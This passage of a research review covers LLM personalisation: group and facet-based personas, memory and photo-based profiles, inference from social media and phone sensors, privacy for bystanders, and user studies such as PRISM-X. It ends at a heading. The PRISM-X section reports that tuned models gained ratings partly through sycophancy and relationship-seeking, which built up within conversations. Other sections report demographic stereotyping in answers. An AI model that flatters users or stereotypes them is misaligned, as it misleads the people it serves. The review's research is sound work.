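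Group personas should help most when there is little data about a user, and the results mostly support this. When Song and colleagues kept only five past items per user, CARD's word overlap on headlines was still 0.216. For the 100 least active users, PROPER's average error on product ratings was 0.303, against 0.327 for private adapters without a group level. But fetching one relevant past item beat PROPER on tweets (0.568), and a written profile with retrieval did much better than PROPER at predicting which paper an author would cite (76 per cent against 69).

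### People alike in one respect

Clustering treats the members of a group as alike in every respect, but the runner with the sore knee may resemble one set of users in how she trains and another in her sense of humour. CoPersona, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), therefore compares users on one "facet" at a time. A language model compares examples from several clusters and names the facets that distinguish the clusters, which for book reviews included genre preference, critical tone and review length. GPT-4o-mini then summarises each user on each facet and labels the evidence as none, weak, moderate or strong. The software builds a graph with one layer per facet, and each layer links each user to the few others most similar on that facet.

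The graph fills gaps in two ways. The model receives short summaries from similar users as text, and a second network blends the user's own vector for each facet with the average of her neighbours' vectors:

blend = γ × own + (1 − γ) × neighbours

This is partial pooling again, except that γ depends on the evidence label instead of the number of choices. It also requires a stronger assumption, that people who are alike on well-documented facets are also alike on the missing ones.

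Between 88 and 100 per cent of the Amazon reviewers tested, depending on the product category, lacked strong evidence on at least one facet. When CoPersona used Qwen2.5-7B to write book reviews in each user's style, its word overlap score was 0.395, compared with 0.362 for the best rival method and 0.291 with no personal information. The book test had only 317 examples, and CoPersona's lead was less than 0.01 for films and CDs. For musical instruments, it did no better than retrieval from the user's own reviews.

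Removing the neighbours' text lowered the score on books by 0.013, and removing the network lowered it by 0.028. Giving the model the user's most recent reviews, instead of those sharing keywords with the request, is a much simpler change, and it raised the score by 0.011, almost as much as including the neighbours' text.

### A shared library of rules

*PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one list of ways a reply can suit a person for all users. The software chooses from this list for each request and does not assign users to groups. To build the list, a language model examined about 66,000 personalised replies and gave 186,000 reasons why they suited their users. Software sorted the reasons into 38 clusters, which the model named and merged into 13 factors. For example, "Constraint Consistency" means respecting the user's practical limits, and "Schema Congruence" means fitting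 an explanation to what the user already knows.

To choose among the factors, the system drafts a reply with all 13 in the prompt. It then removes one factor at a time and measures how much less probable the same draft becomes. It does the same with the model's judgement of which factors are relevant, combines the two scores and keeps the factors that matter most. Commercial models that don't reveal these probabilities pick from the list instead. The user's retrieved history supplies the personal details. For the runner, a rule about practical limits could prompt the model to consider her knee, while a rule about expressive style could be left out.

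This design had the best average score on every measure across four benchmarks and four models. How much it helped to choose factors, rather than list all 13 every time, varied widely by task. With Qwen3-8B, choosing raised word overlap on long texts from 0.272 to 0.338, but raised the score for answering personal questions only from 0.433 to 0.442. Su and colleagues had built the library partly from the long-text benchmark's training data, but had not used the question benchmark. On those questions, picking the same number of factors at random lowered the score by less than 0.02.

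### Learning from individuals or from groups

Gârbacea's (2026) position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the strongest case for individual learning. If 60 per cent of the people who compare replies like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, training on the pooled choices produces a direct model, and the 40 per cent get the wrong style every time. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone is badly served on all three. Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She grants that the theorem does not apply directly, because training uses numerical scores rather than rankings, and concludes only that every way of combining preferences involves choosing whose preferences count.

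The 60/40 example is a good argument against using one model for everyone, but two groups would solve that problem. The argument for individual profiles gets stronger as the number of independent preferences grows, because ten two-way preferences make 1,024 combinations. If preferences tend to go together, far fewer groups are needed, and systems such as PROPER and CoPersona can mix groups instead of creating one for each combination. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent from personalisation on LaMP. Those gains are measured against models that have no personal information, so they don't show that individual profiles work better than groups.

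The first argument for pooling users is that data on each one is scarce. Gârbacea replies that adapters take little computing power to run and that a system can learn from a few well-chosen examples or questions, but in PRISM-X, which used data from real users, tuning to the individual added little to tuning on everyone's choices. Pooling also makes a system easier to check, since a developer can test a dozen group adapters for dangerous advice but not a million private ones. In response, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone and level of detail vary while factual accuracy and safety do not. The assistant could then joke with the runner, but it would give her the same warning signs of a serious knee injury as it gives everyone else.

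### Do personas reproduce stereotypes?

A prompt that gives only a user's age, gender or race leaves the model to fill in the rest from what it associates with that group. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) compares 450 answers to mental-health questions that stated no identity, a straight identity or an LGBTQIA+ identity. One answer to a gay man made assumptions about how gay men live and cope, although he had disclosed nothing about himself beyond being gay. The answers to the other two versions of his question addressed his problem without such assumptions.

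Two much larger studies used questions whose correct answer should not depend on who asks. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) collected 10.5 million responses from seven models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o-mini. They signalled age, gender or race in six ways, including a name, an explicit statement and an earlier conversation. Explicit statements, which demographic prompting uses, produced larger differences between groups than subtler signals. In one health example, Gemma 3 answered yes when given no information about the user. It answered no when the user wrote "I am" followed by any of three genders, but with "The user is", it still answered yes for a non-binary person.

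In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and law on three models, including GPT-5.2. Some prompts imitated an assistant's memory, with notes such as "User is a Black male". They measured how each identity signal shifted the answers from those given with no signal. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, while shifts for the same group correlated at only 0.66 across different kinds of signal. The models therefore reacted more to how the prompt conveyed identity than to which identity it was. Average outcomes can still differ consistently between groups whose shifts are highly correlated, and some gaps did appear. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals favoured Black users and others White users.

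This complicates the stereotype objection but doesn't remove it, because bias is harder to measure and correct when answers don't follow one fixed picture of each group. A test that uses names may miss bias that appears when an assistant's memory contains explicit labels. Checking only the final answers can also miss part of the effect. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports that models' final answers to programming problems referred to the user's nationality 21.6 percentage points less often than their reasoning did.

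Leaving demographics out of the prompt is not enough either, because models infer them. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which users mentioned foods, hobbies or traits that people associate with particular groups, and examined three small models' answers and internal states. All three models inferred gender from these hints, sometimes after the user had stated a different one. Adjusting the internal states towards the stated identity largely corrected this. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a more general remedy, in which the system removes identity details that are irrelevant to the question, writes the content, and only then adapts the style. This reduced differences in answer quality between groups by 77 per cent on average.

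One defence of group personas is that they need not be based on demographics. CARD, PROPER and CoPersona form groups from what people write and choose. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) gives this defence some support. The study drew profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky and used them to create training data for five models. In 13 of 15 recommendation tests, these models predicted real users' likes better than models trained with invented profiles. The approach failed for music, which the profiles seldom mentioned, and brought no gain on PRISM data, where the profiles had to fit fixed categories. A more accurate recommendation can still rely on a stereotype, however, and the comparison measured only accuracy and variety.

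Groups formed from behaviour may also divide users along demographic lines, even if they aren't labelled that way. The risk depends on which behaviour the developer uses. *ExpertIVS* predicted people's demographics from their values alone with an average accuracy ranging from 39.5 per cent in Kenya to 59.2 per cent in the United Kingdom, so values only partly reveal demographics. Writing style may reveal more. Tonneau and colleagues found that rewriting a question in African American Vernacular English was enough to change the answers. Clusters formed from people's writing, as in CARD, could therefore separate users by dialect, and an average score on LaMP would not show this.

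## Profiles drawn from images, sensors and social media

The methods described so far build a profile from what a person types or chooses. Photos, phone sensors and social-media posts also capture things she would not think to tell an assistant. The example of the runner with a sore knee illustrates three ways an assistant can use these sources.

- **Recognition** links a picture to something or someone in her life. The model identifies the shoes in a photo as the pair she bought in March, or the man beside her as her training partner.
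- **Inference** finds an interest or habit that she has never stated. Two years of photos from hill races suggest that she likes climbs.
- **Perception** picks up the present situation. A photo from this morning shows that her knee is swollen.

Recognition and inference mostly add to the stored profile. Perception supplies present context, which a text-only assistant gets only if the user describes it. A model may recognise a user's bicycle in ten photos without inferring that she cycles to work, and *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (2026) has separate questions for each.

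### Recognising a pet and keeping up with it

Early systems of this kind did little more than recognise things. *TAMEing Long Contexts in Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical result as replacing "a yellow puppy" with "your puppy Mochi". Its benchmark, LCMP, tests whether a model also tracks changes in a user's pets, possessions and friends. A long-term attribute, such as a car's colour, holds until the user says it has changed. A short-term attribute, such as a pet's recent health, holds only for a while after the user mentions it, but can override a long-term attribute during that time.

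One of the test subjects is a hamster called Pip. His owner says that his favourite toy is a cardboard tube, and later that he has chewed it to pieces. An easy question asks what happened to the tube. A hard one asks for a safe, cheap replacement, so the model has to combine Pip's lasting taste with his recent loss. (The answer is another cardboard tube.)

Hong and colleagues' system, TAME, needs no training. The model writes new facts into a "dynamic" memory and moves the stable ones into a "static" memory. When a photo arrives, software cuts out the objects in it, matches them with stored images and descriptions, and fetches the relevant entries from both memories. The model then extracts the information it needs to answer the question.

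With InternVL3-8B, a small open model, TAME answered 57 per cent of the hard questions correctly in free text, compared with 38 per cent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 43 per cent without the two memories and to 41 per cent without the extraction step, so selecting from the memory mattered about as much as organising it. *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a blunter selection rule, which tells the model to ignore any remembered object that does not appear in the new image. That rule would cut many irrelevant remarks but, like a search by similarity, could miss the runner's training plan when she sends a photo of her knee.

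One weakness of TAME is that it drops the oldest short-term facts when its dynamic memory exceeds ten items, however much time has passed. The runner's sore knee could disappear from memory within a day if she chats a lot, or stay there long after it has healed if she rarely does. The test would not show this, because it covers only 30 pets, objects and people. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated their attributes and conversations, and an image generator produced many of the pictures.

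### Remembering pictures, preferences and personality

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaVLM*, built a broader profile of the user on top of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model. It has four memories:

- Core memory holds the user's name, age, interests and roles, and how she wants the assistant to talk.
- Semantic memory holds facts, preferences and pictures of her friends, pets and possessions, each cropped from a larger image and paired with a short description.
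- Episodic memory divides past conversations by topic and keeps a summary, keywords and the original exchanges.
- Procedural memory holds goals, plans and habits.

Core and procedural memory keep only the latest version of each entry. The other two only add entries, so if a user switches from one drink to another, both preferences stay on record with their dates.

PersonaVLM also scores the user's personality from 1 to 5 on each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. After each message, the model guesses a new set of scores, p′, and the software updates the stored set, p, unless every guess is neutral:

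new p = λp + (1 − λ)p′

The weight λ on the previous estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over the first 50 turns, so later messages change the estimate less. Suppose the runner's extraversion stands at 4 and a subdued message scores 2. Her estimate would fall to 3 at the start, but only to 3.8 after 50 turns. Seven subdued messages in a row would still bring it down to about 3 at that stage. A bad evening could therefore register as a change of personality, although Nie and colleagues intend the score to measure a long-term trait.

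Before answering a message, the model receives the recent dialogue, the core memory and a description of the user's personality. If it needs more information, it specifies a time period and keywords, and the software searches the other memories from that period. The model can then search again or reply. For images, the software crops out the main objects and compares their vectors with those of the stored pictures.

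Nie and colleagues trained PersonaVLM on synthetic data. A commercial model wrote long conversations for 500 invented people with randomly assigned personalities, and changed some of the people's preferences as the conversations went on. They first trained PersonaVLM on 78,000 examples of managing memory and answering questions, then used reinforcement learning, in which another model scored its answers.

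They tested it on their own benchmark, Persona-MME, which has 2,034 multiple-choice cases about 200 other invented people. About a third of the questions require information from an image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the longer conversations. Guessing would score 50 per cent on personality and 25 per cent on the other two tasks.

| Model | Overall | Visual details | Latest preference | Fit to personality |
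| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 54.6 | 52.1 | 52.6 | 55.0 |
| PersonaVLM | 77.1 | 50.7 | 59.7 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 73.7 | 62.5 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 74.5 | 92.3 |

PersonaVLM beat GPT-4o overall but not GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. It was no better than the untrained model at recalling what was in a picture. Its largest gain was in judging whether a reply suited the user's personality. The same process generated the training and test conversations, so PersonaVLM may partly have learned how each trait appears in conversations generated that way.

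The benchmark also has a rule for conflicting evidence. If someone has said that she only likes classical music and later shares a photo from a rock concert, the benchmark treats the answer that matches the photo as correct, though a real person might have gone only for a friend's birthday.

Gemini 2.5 Pro compared free-text answers to 200 questions and rated PersonaVLM's above GPT-4o's 79 per cent of the time. Users might judge some of the answers differently, such as a published reply that recommends a big birthday party with the words "hello, high extraversion!" More realistic test material is starting to appear. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) introduces ReaLMem, a benchmark made from real people's photo archives, which span more than six years and include the owners' annotations.

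### Finding interests in social-media posts

Social-media timelines show what people do over months or years, mixed with jokes, reposts and one-off events. *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find people's interests in these timelines. The researchers chose 171 ordinary users from 8,000 accounts, excluding celebrities, brands and people who mostly repost. Each timeline has up to 200 posts from two years, with text, images and dates.

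To create reference profiles, Gemini 3 Flash listed the interests visible in each post, and software merged the duplicates. An interest counted as stable if it had enough support from at least three posts spread over two or more months. Otherwise, it counted as recent if it appeared in at least two posts from the last 90 days. Another model checked the profiles, then five annotators compared them with the posts and changed about 12 per cent of the tags. This left 2,597 tags in seven areas, including food, gaming and pets.

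The tested models received the text, dates and image captions for 100 of these users. GPT-5.4 was best at finding specific interests. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's tags that were correct with the share of all correct tags that it found.

| What GPT-5.4 had to find | Whole timeline at once | Twenty posts at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of interest | 0.84 | 0.83 |
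| Specific interests | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Stable interests | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Recent interests | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Scores fall for specific interests mainly because models generalise too much. When given whole timelines, they named an average of 1.5 interests per area, while the reference profiles had 3.4. For one user, GPT-5.4 reduced seven tags, including birthday cake, coffee and casual dining, to "sweets and desserts" and "restaurants and dining out". The instructions asked for few, broad tags, but removing that request raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score only from 0.24 to 0.25.

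Interests that showed up clearly in pictures were easier to find. Given whole timelines, GPT-5.4 scored 0.52 on pets but 0.27 on travel, where the evidence is often a passing remark. Models also inferred interests that users didn't have. GPT-5.4 listed gaming as an interest of a wrestling fan because five of the fan's 187 posts mentioned video games, all in connection with wrestling.

Models did worst on recent interests because they labelled 70 to 90 per cent of the interests they found as stable, whatever the dates. For one traveller, GPT-5.4 listed the Netherlands as a recent interest and Amsterdam as a stable one, although both came from the same trip. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do not track how evidence is spread over time. The instructions were also vague, calling recent interests "newer" without mentioning the 90-day limit. Even the annotators agreed less about whether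 an interest was stable or recent (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it belonged in the profile (0.72).

Using these interests in a reply was also difficult. When GPT-5.4 made recommendations from the full timeline, GPT-5.5 rated its replies 4.3 out of 5 for fluency and 4.0 for concreteness, but only 2.4 for using the right interests. A 3 means that the reply clearly centred on one of them. These ratings can't be compared directly with F1 scores, so they don't show how much is lost between the profile and the reply.

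Errors in a profile carry over into the replies. In 15 of 18 combinations of model and profiling method, users with more accurate profiles got replies that made significantly better use of their interests. Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced one user's seven food interests to two, then ignored food and recommended astrophotography. But an intermediate profile isn't always harmful, as GPT-5.4 used the right interests slightly more when it worked from its own profile than from the full timeline (2.5 against 2.4).

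Three annotators also rated 30 of the replies, and their average ratings for use of interests correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.58. However, they judged the replies against the reference profiles, and the people who wrote the posts took no part.

### Inferring habits from a phone

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) consulted the people they profiled in *SensorPersona*. Twenty volunteers aged 18 to 63 went about their normal lives with an app that recorded sound, movement, location, network names, steps, battery level and screen brightness. The app collected 1,580 hours of data over up to three months. SensorPersona turns such data into a profile in five steps.

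1. Software converts each signal into text. It transcribes speech, labels the emotional tone, separates the user's voice from other people's and looks up places within 100 metres.
2. It merges consecutive moments that are alike, such as a long stretch at a desk.
3. A language model writes short, dated episodes about the user's movements and social interactions.
4. The model infers lasting traits from these episodes, such as "frequent cross-border traveler", and stores each trait with its evidence.
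5. The software groups similar traits, and a model checks whether a new one repeats or contradicts an old one. If they conflict, the system keeps both and adjusts their weights.

A trait's weight is

w = n × e^(−d/30)

where n is the number of supporting episodes and d is the number of days since the latest one. A habit with ten episodes, the last of them 30 days ago, has a weight of 3.7, so a new habit with four episodes from today outweighs it. One more episode of the old habit would raise its weight to 11. This suits habits that stop and start again. In one participant's data, a winter break brought in several new traits, and an older one quickly regained its weight in March. PersonaVLM's running average has no such mechanism and would have to relearn a trait message by message.

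To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues asked participants to list their own traits. Two existing systems for interpreting sensor data found only about 25 per cent of these. SensorPersona's recall, the share of listed traits it found, was up to 31.4 per cent higher than that of rival systems. The researchers used a language model to determine what counted as a match.

The same 20 people then rated their inferred profiles and tried ChatGPT with those profiles on their own questions. They rated SensorPersona above the rival systems for both profiles and replies. Among the eight people with more than 100 hours of data, its average rating was 4.53 out of 5, compared with 3.45 for the rival system. Some people gave high ratings to profiles that matched their own lists poorly. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the system found real traits that people had overlooked, and some participants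 said so. But people tend to accept plausible descriptions of their character, so a high rating is weaker evidence than a match with a trait they had listed beforehand.

This is the only one of the four main studies in which the people profiled judged the results, and it measured their satisfaction with individual replies. The other three, PersonaVLM, TAME and SocialPersona, tested recognition, recall and inference on fixed data. None of the four measured engagement or motivation.

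### Bystanders and facts the user never told

The volunteers in the SensorPersona study gave their consent and could pause the recording, but the app also picked up the voices of people they talked to. The software has to process a voice to tell whether it is the user's. Yang and colleagues collect no images, store the inferred profile on the phone and anonymise what they send to outside models, but a conversation can still reveal a friend's illness or debts without naming the friend.

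Photos raise the same problem, because an album's owner can agree to be profiled herself but can't agree for the other people in her pictures. For *PhotoBench* (2026), a test of searching real photo albums, software grouped the faces in each album, and annotators labelled the recurring ones with likely roles such as spouse or colleague.

Users also lose some control over what they reveal about themselves. *CUE-Mem* (2026) tests whether models can learn facts about a user from recurring background sights and sounds that the user may not have noticed sharing. Yang and colleagues give "prefers elevators over stairs due to physical discomfort" as an example of a trait a profile might hold. This is health information that the user may never have mentioned to anyone. A safeguard such as Claude's default of leaving health topics out of memory would have to cover what the software infers as well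 as what the user says.

As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues excluded health, politics and demographics from the SocialPersona profiles and withheld the original images from the public release. However, they took the posts from public accounts instead of recruiting volunteers. Their appendix also reproduces some posts word for word with dates, which could let a reader find the accounts.

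## One-session experiments with assistants and persuasive messages

Most of the tests described so far scored a model's output against records of what people had written or chosen, or used another model to judge it. Researchers who recruit users can test whether people respond better to an assistant that has information about them. If they assign people to versions at random, or show everyone all the versions without labels, they can attribute a consistent difference in response to the versions.

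### Four models compared blind

The largest experiment of this kind is PRISM-X, which Kirk and colleagues ran in September 2025 and published in May 2026. They invited back 530 of the people who had rated chatbot replies for PRISM two years earlier. The participants came from 52 countries by birth, though nearly half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

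- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B
- a prompted model, a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a profile of the person in its system prompt
- a pooled model, the 8B model after preference fine-tuning on everyone's PRISM choices
- an individual model, which had the same training plus a learned vector for each person (personalised DPO)

Participants completed four rounds, one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed an opening message, saw four replies side by side and picked the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10, though they did not actually pay.

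| Model | First choice | Rating (0–100), compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic | Length of first reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted with a profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 |
| Tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 |
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 |

People clearly preferred both tuned models to the generic one. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the individual model led the generic one by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

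Its lead over the pooled model was much smaller, at 1.5 points on the rating, 1.8 points on a separate 100-point scale of how engaging the conversation was, and 10 cents on the price. The gaps on both ratings were significant, but those in price and first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. After the full conversations, people ranked the two models first about equally often. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on many people's choices, which is not personalisation in the sense used here.

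One possible reason is that people largely want the same things from an assistant. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may adapt to people indirectly. Someone who cares about religion tends to ask about religion, and the model can learn what kind of answer suits such questions without information about the user. The individual model also had little data to learn from, since PRISM contained only about five conversations per person, all two years old.

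Behaviour differed less clearly between the models than ratings did. People were slightly more likely to write first to the individual model than to the generic one (the odds were 1.14 times as high), and they wrote more to it overall. The pooled model had no such advantage, despite its higher ratings. Favourites based on ratings and on prices matched in 72 per cent of cases, but those based on behaviour matched stated preferences in only 30 to 39 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance. Measuring engagement only by messages would often have identified the wrong favourite.

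Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between their versions of putting a profile in the prompt as minimal, but the average scores suggest larger differences. Prompts with demographic facts alone averaged 52, while prompts that added a summary of the person's preferences averaged 59. The regression results imply that the generic model also averaged about 59. Compared with the generic model, adding only demographic facts therefore seems to have lowered scores, while including the summary seems to have made little difference.

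Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models with prompts they had not optimised, and they expect prompting to work better in frontier models. Commercial assistants mostly personalise by adding text to the input of far larger models. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of demographic prompts in small models, but it is weak evidence about memory in ChatGPT or Claude.

### Longer, more flattering replies

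Differences in reply length explain part of these results. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57, and the prompted models wrote the shortest replies. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted models no longer did significantly worse than the generic one in first choices or rankings. The pooled model's advantage also shrank considerably. The individual model kept a significant lead over the generic one on every measure they rechecked. Its small lead over the pooled model can't be due to length, because the two models' first replies were equally long on average.

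Tuning also changed the character of the replies, which GPT-5.4 scored from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other models on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. People gave higher ratings to replies with more of each trait, even after adjustment for length. An extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more rating points, a point of sycophancy with 2.3 and a point of relationship-seeking with 1.1.

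Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution to the tuned models' higher ratings: about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are associations, so the true contributions could differ. Still, nearly half of the gain from these three traits seems to come from sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may not serve users well. Sycophancy also built up within conversations. After a more sycophantic reply, users tended to become more agreeable, and the model then became more sycophantic.

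This comparison groups the two tuned models together, so it doesn't show whether tuning to an individual produces more sycophancy than training on pooled choices. Either kind of training could be a problem for the runner with the sore knee, who might give her highest rating to the reply that approves of her hard plan.

### Which information people want an assistant to use

After the conversations, participants read descriptions of six ways to personalise an assistant and rated each for usefulness, comfort and how much control it left them. The table shows the average of the three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

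| Source of information | Acceptability |
| --- | --- |
| Preferences the user has written down | 76 |
| The user's ratings of replies | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological traits, including mood and mental health | 50 |
| Physical reactions recorded by camera | 36 |

People preferred methods in which they supply the information themselves (74 on average) to methods that collect or infer it (53). Participants rated chat history, which most commercial memory features use, at 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. However, they were judging short descriptions of the methods, and they had just spent most of an hour rating replies, which may have made rating replies seem a more natural method.

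Written preferences also lasted well. Kirk and colleagues showed people their own 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, and 92 per cent agreed that the description still represented their preferences. Even so, 47 per cent made changes when they had the chance. One common type of change made a rule depend on the situation, for example by asking for different behaviour in research and in creative work, so a stable preference can still need conditions.

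### Simulated users against real ones

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from their demographics and written statements. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their rankings put the four models in the same overall order as the real participants' rankings. When they read the real conversations instead, their rankings reversed the top two models, so the small advantage of individual tuning disappeared.

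The simulated users did much worse at predicting individuals. A simulated user picked the real person's favourite model 32 per cent of the time after its own conversations and 40 per cent after reading the person's real ones, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 per cent of the time, which is a reasonable upper limit.

A model's position in the list also strongly affected how the simulated users ranked it. In the version with their own conversations, they ranked the first model best in 45 per cent of rounds and the last in 7 per cent, while real people ranked the model in each of the four positions best in 23 to 29 per cent. The simulated users were also more flattering and more willing to talk about themselves than real people, and they chose less varied topics.

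This weakens several of the results on building profiles. VARS, the memory system that learns from the user's next message, was tested with simulated users, and GPT-4o played the part of real users to judge personalised DPO. Such tests may rank methods correctly on average but reveal little about whether a method suits a particular person, which is the purpose of personalisation. GPT-4o is now an old model and the role-play instructions were simple, so better simulations may be possible.

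### Fewer messages, more highlighting

People may send an assistant fewer messages only because they have less to explain. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), 331 people wrote a marketing campaign with a generic, partly personalised or fully personalised assistant. Those with the fully personalised assistant sent 2.3 fewer messages than those with the generic one, a large difference given the average of 5.8. Their campaigns were about the same length.

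Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, found the opposite pattern, with more activity and a worse experience. They asked 46 people to read two opposing newspaper articles and write an argumentative essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. For 24 of them, the model drew only on passages they had highlighted while reading. For the other 22, it drew on the full articles, regardless of what they highlighted. All participants knew whether their highlights determined what the model drew on.

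In the table, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and r is a rank-based measure that runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

| Measure | Full articles | Own highlights | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlights made | 7.2 | 23.0 | d = 1.35 |
| Reading time | 393 seconds | 570 seconds | d = 0.73 |
| Edits while writing | 1,847 | 588 | d = 1.12 |
| Share of the essay left as the AI wrote it | 71% | 92% | d = 1.01 |
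| Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | r = 0.43 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 4.8 | 3.7 | r = 0.44 |

People in the personalised group also gave themselves less credit for the essay. Qin and colleagues conclude that highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" rather than understanding the text. The personalised group marked 45 per cent of the text, too much to separate important passages from the rest, while the other group marked 5 per cent. Within the personalised group, those who marked more text felt less ownership and less satisfaction.

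However, the design itself partly explains the rise in highlighting, because the model needed highlights to work from and people had to make them whether or not they found the articles engaging. People may also have spent some of the extra reading time marking text. The material the model could use differed between groups too, so a narrower choice of sources may have affected the writing.

The personalisation covered a single task and was based on what each person marked that day. An assistant with a stored profile would not require the same work, so memory features may not cause the same loss of ownership. Qin and colleagues did not measure essay quality, and the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. Still, the experiment shows that time and activity can rise while people feel less in control of the result.

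### Apps written for one person

A language model can also use personal information to design a whole application. Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, gave each of 300 people one of five kinds of tool to help them walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. One kind was an ordinary tracker that was the same for everyone with a given goal. For the other four, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a separate tool for each participant. These four differed in whether the model received the person's own account of their interests and motivations and whether the person could ask for up to three revisions, with one kind for each combination. A participant trying to cut screen time, for instance, got a record player whose sleeve filled up as they cut their hours on screens.

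All 300 people wrote about their interests, even when the model would never receive the text. This controlled for the possibility that reflecting on one's motives itself increases motivation.

The main analysis, specified in advance, compared the tracker with the generated apps on six outcomes, including intention to change, perceived choice and satisfaction, and found no significant difference. The largest difference was 0.22 standard deviations, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 or more, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. Because the analysis combined personalised and unpersonalised apps, it tested whether generating an app helps, not whether personalising it does.

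The evidence on personalisation comes from exploratory comparisons between the personalised app and the plain generated one, with 60 people in each group.

- The personalised app felt more personally built (d = 0.54).
- People felt more ownership of it, with an average of 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.9 (d = 0.42).
- They reported more choice in what they were doing (d = 0.36).

Perceived choice is the closest of these to motivation, but its result is the weakest. It was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and answers to the three questions used to measure it were not very consistent. The gain in ownership also mostly disappeared when people could revise their personalised app (3.2 out of 5). Each revision rebuilt the whole app, so it could remove personal details that the user wanted to keep.

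The plain tracker had the highest average scores of the five tools for intention to change and likelihood of adoption, but the differences were not significant. People with the tracker finished the study in a median of 8 minutes, compared with 21 for those with the personalised app. People felt that the personalised app was their own, but they did not want to use it more than others wanted to use a ready-made tool.

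### Messages matched to personality

Health apps often send short prompts to exercise, and developers hope that people will respond better if the wording suits their personality. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, tested this with 90 people who intended to be active. Each described five moments from the past week, including their mood, location and plans for exercise. For each moment, GPT-4o decided whether a message would have been appropriate and, if so, wrote one. It did this eight times, using four methods of writing, each with and without the person's Big Five personality scores.

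Participants rated 2,345 messages, some written with the trait scores and some without. Each person's ratings showed no detectable difference between the two kinds on any of 17 outcomes, including relevance, engagement and effectiveness. The estimated effects were all very small, below 0.07 on the statistical model's scale. Elaborate methods, such as fine-tuning or retrieving examples, did no better than a simple prompt.

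A second analysis compared people with one another and found that those who had received a higher proportion of personality-matched messages gave better ratings on 14 of the 17 outcomes. On most measures of quality, the predicted difference between the lowest and highest proportions was around 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Hofer and colleagues suggest that a matching style may build rapport over many messages, even if no single message seems better.

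That is possible, but this study supports it only weakly. The proportions resulted from GPT-4o's decisions about when to send a message, not from random assignment, and ranged only from 40 to 57 per cent. The average participant saw about 26 messages, so the two extremes differed by only four or five matched messages. Matched messages had no measurable advantage of their own, so it would be surprising if so few of them changed someone's opinion of all the others. Unmeasured differences between participants are at least as likely an explanation.

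### The cost of a wrong profile

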